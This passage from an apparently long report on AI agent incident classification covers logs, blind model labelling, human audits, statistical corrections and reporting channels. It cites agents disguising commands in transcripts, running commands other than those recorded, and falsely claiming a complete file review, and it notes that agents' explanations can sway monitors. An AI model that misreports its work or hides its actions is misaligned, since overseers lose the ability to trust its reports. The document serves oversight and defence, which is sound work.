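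The most disputed proposal is a safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. GovAI suggests testing the idea in pilot schemes. Hoefer explains that it is needed because a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects its report to appear in court will have its lawyers write it, and they will choose the mildest category they can defend.

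Existing laws give companies that report only limited protection. The EU does not treat a report as an admission, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the state may still pass them to other authorities. Broader protection could let a company use a report to escape responsibility for negligence, leaving the victims without a remedy. A narrower protection would stop others from using the report itself against the company but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also lapse if the company reported late or knowingly left something out, which would give it a reason to report before it had settled on a flattering category.

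## Combining the three in one procedure

A company can have the agent, another model and its own analysts all classify the same failure if it collects their labels in an order that keeps one from copying another. No study discussed here has tested the whole procedure below. Experiments or real incidents support some of the steps, and the rest are proposals based on the known weaknesses of each classifier.

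| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Store records where the agent can't edit them | A real incident, in which OpenAI's agents disguised commands in about 7% of transcripts |
| 2. Take the agent's report before anyone challenges it | Proposal. Experiments support structured forms, but not this timing |
| 3. Check the report's factual claims against the records | Experiments on test tasks and real coding sessions |
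| 4. Have a model label the case without seeing the report | Partly tested. Hiding an agent's reasoning changed a monitor's verdicts, but nobody has tried hiding only its closing report |
| 5. Send serious, disputed and randomly chosen cases to people | Partly tested, on computer code and not on incidents |
| 6. Record who assigned each label and why | Proposal |

### Before a person reads the case

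According to METR, the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a different command from the one that appeared in the transcript. The file server's or network's own logs would still contain the files and addresses the agents reached. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a format that reveals unauthorised changes, and recording who opens them.

In case investigators also want to run the agent again, Ezell and colleagues advise keeping the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. They suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if someone opens an investigation, with longer periods for agents that can spend money or use people's accounts. In the file review, the default period would have to exceed two months.

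The company's software should request the agent's report automatically when the run ends, in a form such as the evidence contract. Once a user has written "you skipped the payment code", the agent may agree whether or not that is true, and its answer no longer shows what it would have reported without the user's claim. Later answers are still useful, but the software should store them in a separate field instead of overwriting the original.

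A program should check every claim that involves counting. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues left the counting to a program and kept the transcript from the judging model, so the judge could not miscount the files. Checking the log can disprove a claim like "I read all 40 files" but can't fully confirm it, because many agents that opened every file did not display every line.

A model or a person has to judge claims about meaning. *Transect* (2026), a tool for studying long agent runs, has some scanners that extract recorded facts without a model and others that use a model to classify behaviour. Word searches are a poor substitute for the model. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used other words.

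The model then labels the case from the records and the program's findings. It shouldn't see the agent's report yet, because a plausible excuse can sway it. Anthropic's monitor, for example, flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them. A closing report might have a similar effect, though that is an inference. The label "false report" has to come from the previous step, because the model can't judge a report it hasn't seen. After saving the model's label, the company can run the model again with the report and the reasoning included, since they sometimes contain the only sign of a problem.

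The classifier also needs a way to reject all the categories. According to *Transect*, forcing a choice among unsuitable categories can produce labels that are consistent but wrong, and a test of repeatability would not detect this. Dubois and colleagues also recommend an "other" category. They ask the classifier to explain its answer before giving the label and to cite the relevant passage, because model outputs sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript.

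This procedure can be expensive. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Those transcripts were exceptionally long and the model went through them many times, so a routine run should cost far less.

### Which cases people should read

A person should see a case immediately if it may involve injury, a large loss, access to an outside organisation's systems or a legal reporting deadline, even if the classifier labels it minor with high confidence. Disputed cases come next, such as those where the agent's report contradicts the log, two models assign different labels, or the classifier changes its label after receiving the agent's explanation.

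One option is to accept every label on which the models agree. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation*, tested a version of this on 2,770 code files. Models labelled each file independently, and people reviewed the files where the models disagreed or were unsure.

| Task | Share sent to people | Errors in labels accepted without review |
|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 0% | 0.9% |
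| Is this web development? | 7% | 4.8% |
| Which of five kinds of web code is this? | 33% | 8.5% |
| What new category would fit this file? | 67% | 16.4% |

The models agreed on more wrong answers as the tasks got harder, and a team that reviewed only disagreements would miss these errors. Classifying incidents is probably more like the harder tasks than the JavaScript question. The models date from 2024, so current ones may make fewer errors. People were right in at least 96% of the cases they reviewed, but they could read the models' reasoning first, so this figure doesn't measure independent human judgement. The results for the hardest task are also inconsistent, because the accuracy figures for reviewed and unreviewed files imply about 92% overall, but the published figure is 85.5%.

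A random sample of the remaining cases is therefore essential. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a failure. Its classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

People read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000, which at 20 minutes each takes 195 hours instead of more than 3,300. About 85% of the flags are false alarms, even though the classifier classifies about 95% of ordinary transcripts correctly, because ordinary transcripts far outnumber failures.

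The company could make the classifier less sensitive. If it then caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the other transcripts, people would read 278 transcripts, and the classifier would miss 20 failures instead of ten. Whether saving about 100 hours is worth missing ten more failures depends on what an average missed failure costs.

### What an audit of unflagged cases can show

The company doesn't know that it missed ten failures. To find out, reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the 9,415 that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose they find nothing. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained failures, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts with failures is therefore about 1%, which means up to 94 missed failures. (A quick approximation for a sample of n with no failures is 3/n.)

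An audit that finds no missed failures is only weak reassurance. The classifier caught 90 failures but may have missed as many as 94, so it might be catching only 49% of them. The audit had about a 72% chance of finding nothing even though the classifier had missed ten failures. Finding one would have raised the upper bound from 94 to nearly 150.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, the bound of 94 becomes about 117. Reviewers may skim a transcript if they know it was not flagged, so the company should mix flagged and unflagged transcripts and hide the classifier's labels. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping raters unaware of both the classifier's output and the result the researcher expects.

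The company can test its reviewers by planting a few failures among the cases they review. Smyth and colleagues checked each defect they planted by confirming that a model reported it when given only the relevant files, and didn't report it after they had removed it. The company could use the same check to discard planted failures that are too obscure to be a fair test.

A random sample is best for estimating how many failures the classifier missed, but it's inefficient for finding them. Suppose the classifier gives each transcript a score, and eight of the ten missed failures are among the 1,000 transcripts just below the threshold. If reviewers read 200 of those and 100 of the others, they have about an 84% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 28% for a random 300. But if the 100 others are clean, up to 250 failures could still be among the remaining 8,415 transcripts,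 so the company learns much less about failures that scored far below the threshold. A sensible compromise is to draw both samples every month and calculate their results separately. Combining them as if they were one random sample would overstate the miss rate.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend covering both successful and failed runs, and every category, including rare ones. For a category with three cases a month, this may mean reading all three.

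### Correcting a count for known errors

If people read all 585 flagged transcripts, they will know that 90 are real. A company that wants only a monthly total might not have them read every one, and it can't report 585 failures when there are 100. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

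failures = (flags − false-alarm rate × transcripts) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (585 − 0.05 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 85 / 0.85 = 100. If the classifier flags 670 transcripts the following month, an increase of only 15%, the corrected count of failures doubles to 200.

The company has to estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have labelled, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also explains, and it needs a great many of them when failures are rare. With 100 known failures and 500 ordinary transcripts, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0 to about 310 failures. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. The corrected count should be 41 if that rate is really 5.5%, and 158 if it is 4.5%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would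 take about 7,300 ordinary transcripts. For a failure this rare, reading the flagged transcripts is much less work than correcting the count.

The correction works better for common labels. If 3,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contained incomplete work, the same 600 labelled transcripts would give an interval of roughly 2,700 to 3,300.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if failures become more or less common, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can go badly wrong when those rates differ between the models being judged. He had a judging model mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of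 error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from the true difference. The judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers, so the correction magnified the error.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each judged model and publishing them with the result. His preferred method starts from people's labels on a sample of that model's answers, and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the sample and the full set. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. He advises treating every estimate with caution when the judge is that poor.

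A new agent can therefore make an incident team's count wrong even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the new agent fails as often as the old one but writes smoother explanations, and the classifier now catches only 60% of its failures. The classifier flags 555 transcripts, the old formula gives a count of 65, and the company wrongly concludes that failures fell by 35%.

### Held-out cases and when to test again

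When a team revises a prompt by studying the errors it produces, the prompt can end up working well only on the cases the team studied, as may have happened in MIT's pilot. Before writing any prompt, the team should set aside some human-labelled cases and use them only for the final test.

The worked example in Dubois and colleagues shows how easily a team can tune on its test cases. Their refusal classifier labelled 99% of 400 labelled cases correctly. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to a definition and ran the classifier again on the same validation set. The change was sensible, but the second run can't measure how well the new wording works on transcripts nobody has studied. Once a team has used a test set to change the prompt, it needs a new test set to measure that.

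The team should repeat the test after any of these changes:

- The classifier's model changes. Dubois and colleagues warn that models respond differently to the same instructions, so the whole setup needs testing again.
- Someone edits the prompt or the codebook. People should relabel part of the test set under the new rules, because the old answers may no longer be correct.
- The agent changes, or starts doing a different kind of work.

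Sidhu and colleagues also suggest recalibrating at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly. A company that uses a hosted model may not hear about every update, so it could also run the classifier each week on the same hundred transcripts and look for labels that change.

When the codebook changes, the team should apply the old and new versions to the same month's cases. If the old definition of "stalled progress" fits 40 of them and the new one fits 25, a fall from 40 to 25 in the published chart is due to the change in wording.

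### Why users need a way to report failures

Some failures don't appear in any log. The accountants in the file review found the double payments without seeing a transcript, and the company could have connected the loss to the agent only if the accountants had somewhere to report it.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for keeping a channel for human reports. It covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. For the AI services, 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' reports.

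The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers, so the share from customers is smaller. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the 38.3% share may have fallen since. Most of the serious incidents were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, not misbehaving agents. But 14.5% involved invalid output, which users often noticed first. Monitors that measure speed and error messages can miss invalid output when the service returns it promptly.

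Human reports take more work to handle. Microsoft had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' reports. Including the conversation's identifier in the report reduces this work. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI's users can do this when they send feedback, and the company can then find the matching logs. Users only have to describe what went wrong and don't need to diagnose it.

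Sidhu and colleagues found an explicit reporting channel in the published safety frameworks of six of 11 AI developers. The other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention.

User reports should go to a person even if the classifier didn't flag the transcript. If that person confirms a failure the classifier missed, the team can add it to its development cases. But users report what they notice and care about, so their reports can't replace the random audit.

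### What the final record should contain

A single field called "incident type" would hide how much of the classification came from a log and how much from somebody's opinion. For the file review, the record might look like this after two months:

| Judgement | Label | Who assigned it | Reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 12 of 40 files not opened | Log-checking program | File server's log | Known |
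| What happened | False claim of a complete review | Program, confirmed by an engineer | Closing message contradicts the log | Known |
| Cause | Stopped early, reason unclear | Model classifier, left unchanged by the engineer | No error message in the transcript | Unknown |
| Severity | Financial loss (previously "no known loss") | Analyst | Ledger and suppliers' letters | Estimated |
| Duty to report | None for this company | Lawyer | It did not build the model | Known |

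The options "known", "estimated" and "unknown" come from Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template, which uses them for dates and numbers of victims. The template also links initial, follow-up and final reports under one identifier, so a later label doesn't erase the earlier one. For a model's label, the record should include the model's version and the exact prompt. Without them, nobody can tell which labels came from a classifier later found to be faulty.

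### Signs that the procedure is failing

Some warning signs are visible in the records without a special study:

- A category empties just after a model update. The agent may have improved, but the classifier may also have stopped recognising the failure. Running the old classifier on the new transcripts, and reading a few of them, should help to separate the two.
- Reviewers never overrule the model. If it mislabels one case in ten, the chance that 100 reviewed cases contain no mistake is about 0.003%. The reviewers are probably approving labels without reading the transcripts, and a few planted errors would confirm it.
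- The corrected count is negative. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 3% and nobody measured it again, the formula would turn 100 real failures into −133.
- "None of the above" grows every month, which suggests a new kind of failure, or nobody ever uses it, which suggests that the classifier is forcing cases into the wrong categories.
- Alerts pile up and someone raises the threshold to clear them. Sidhu and colleagues would prohibit any filter that hides high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly.
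- Users keep reporting failures that the classifier did not flag, while the monthly audit finds none.
- Kappa between the human coders rises after they start seeing the model's labels. They may be copying the model.
- Managers' or lawyers' changes to labels nearly always make the incident less serious or move the blame to the customer.
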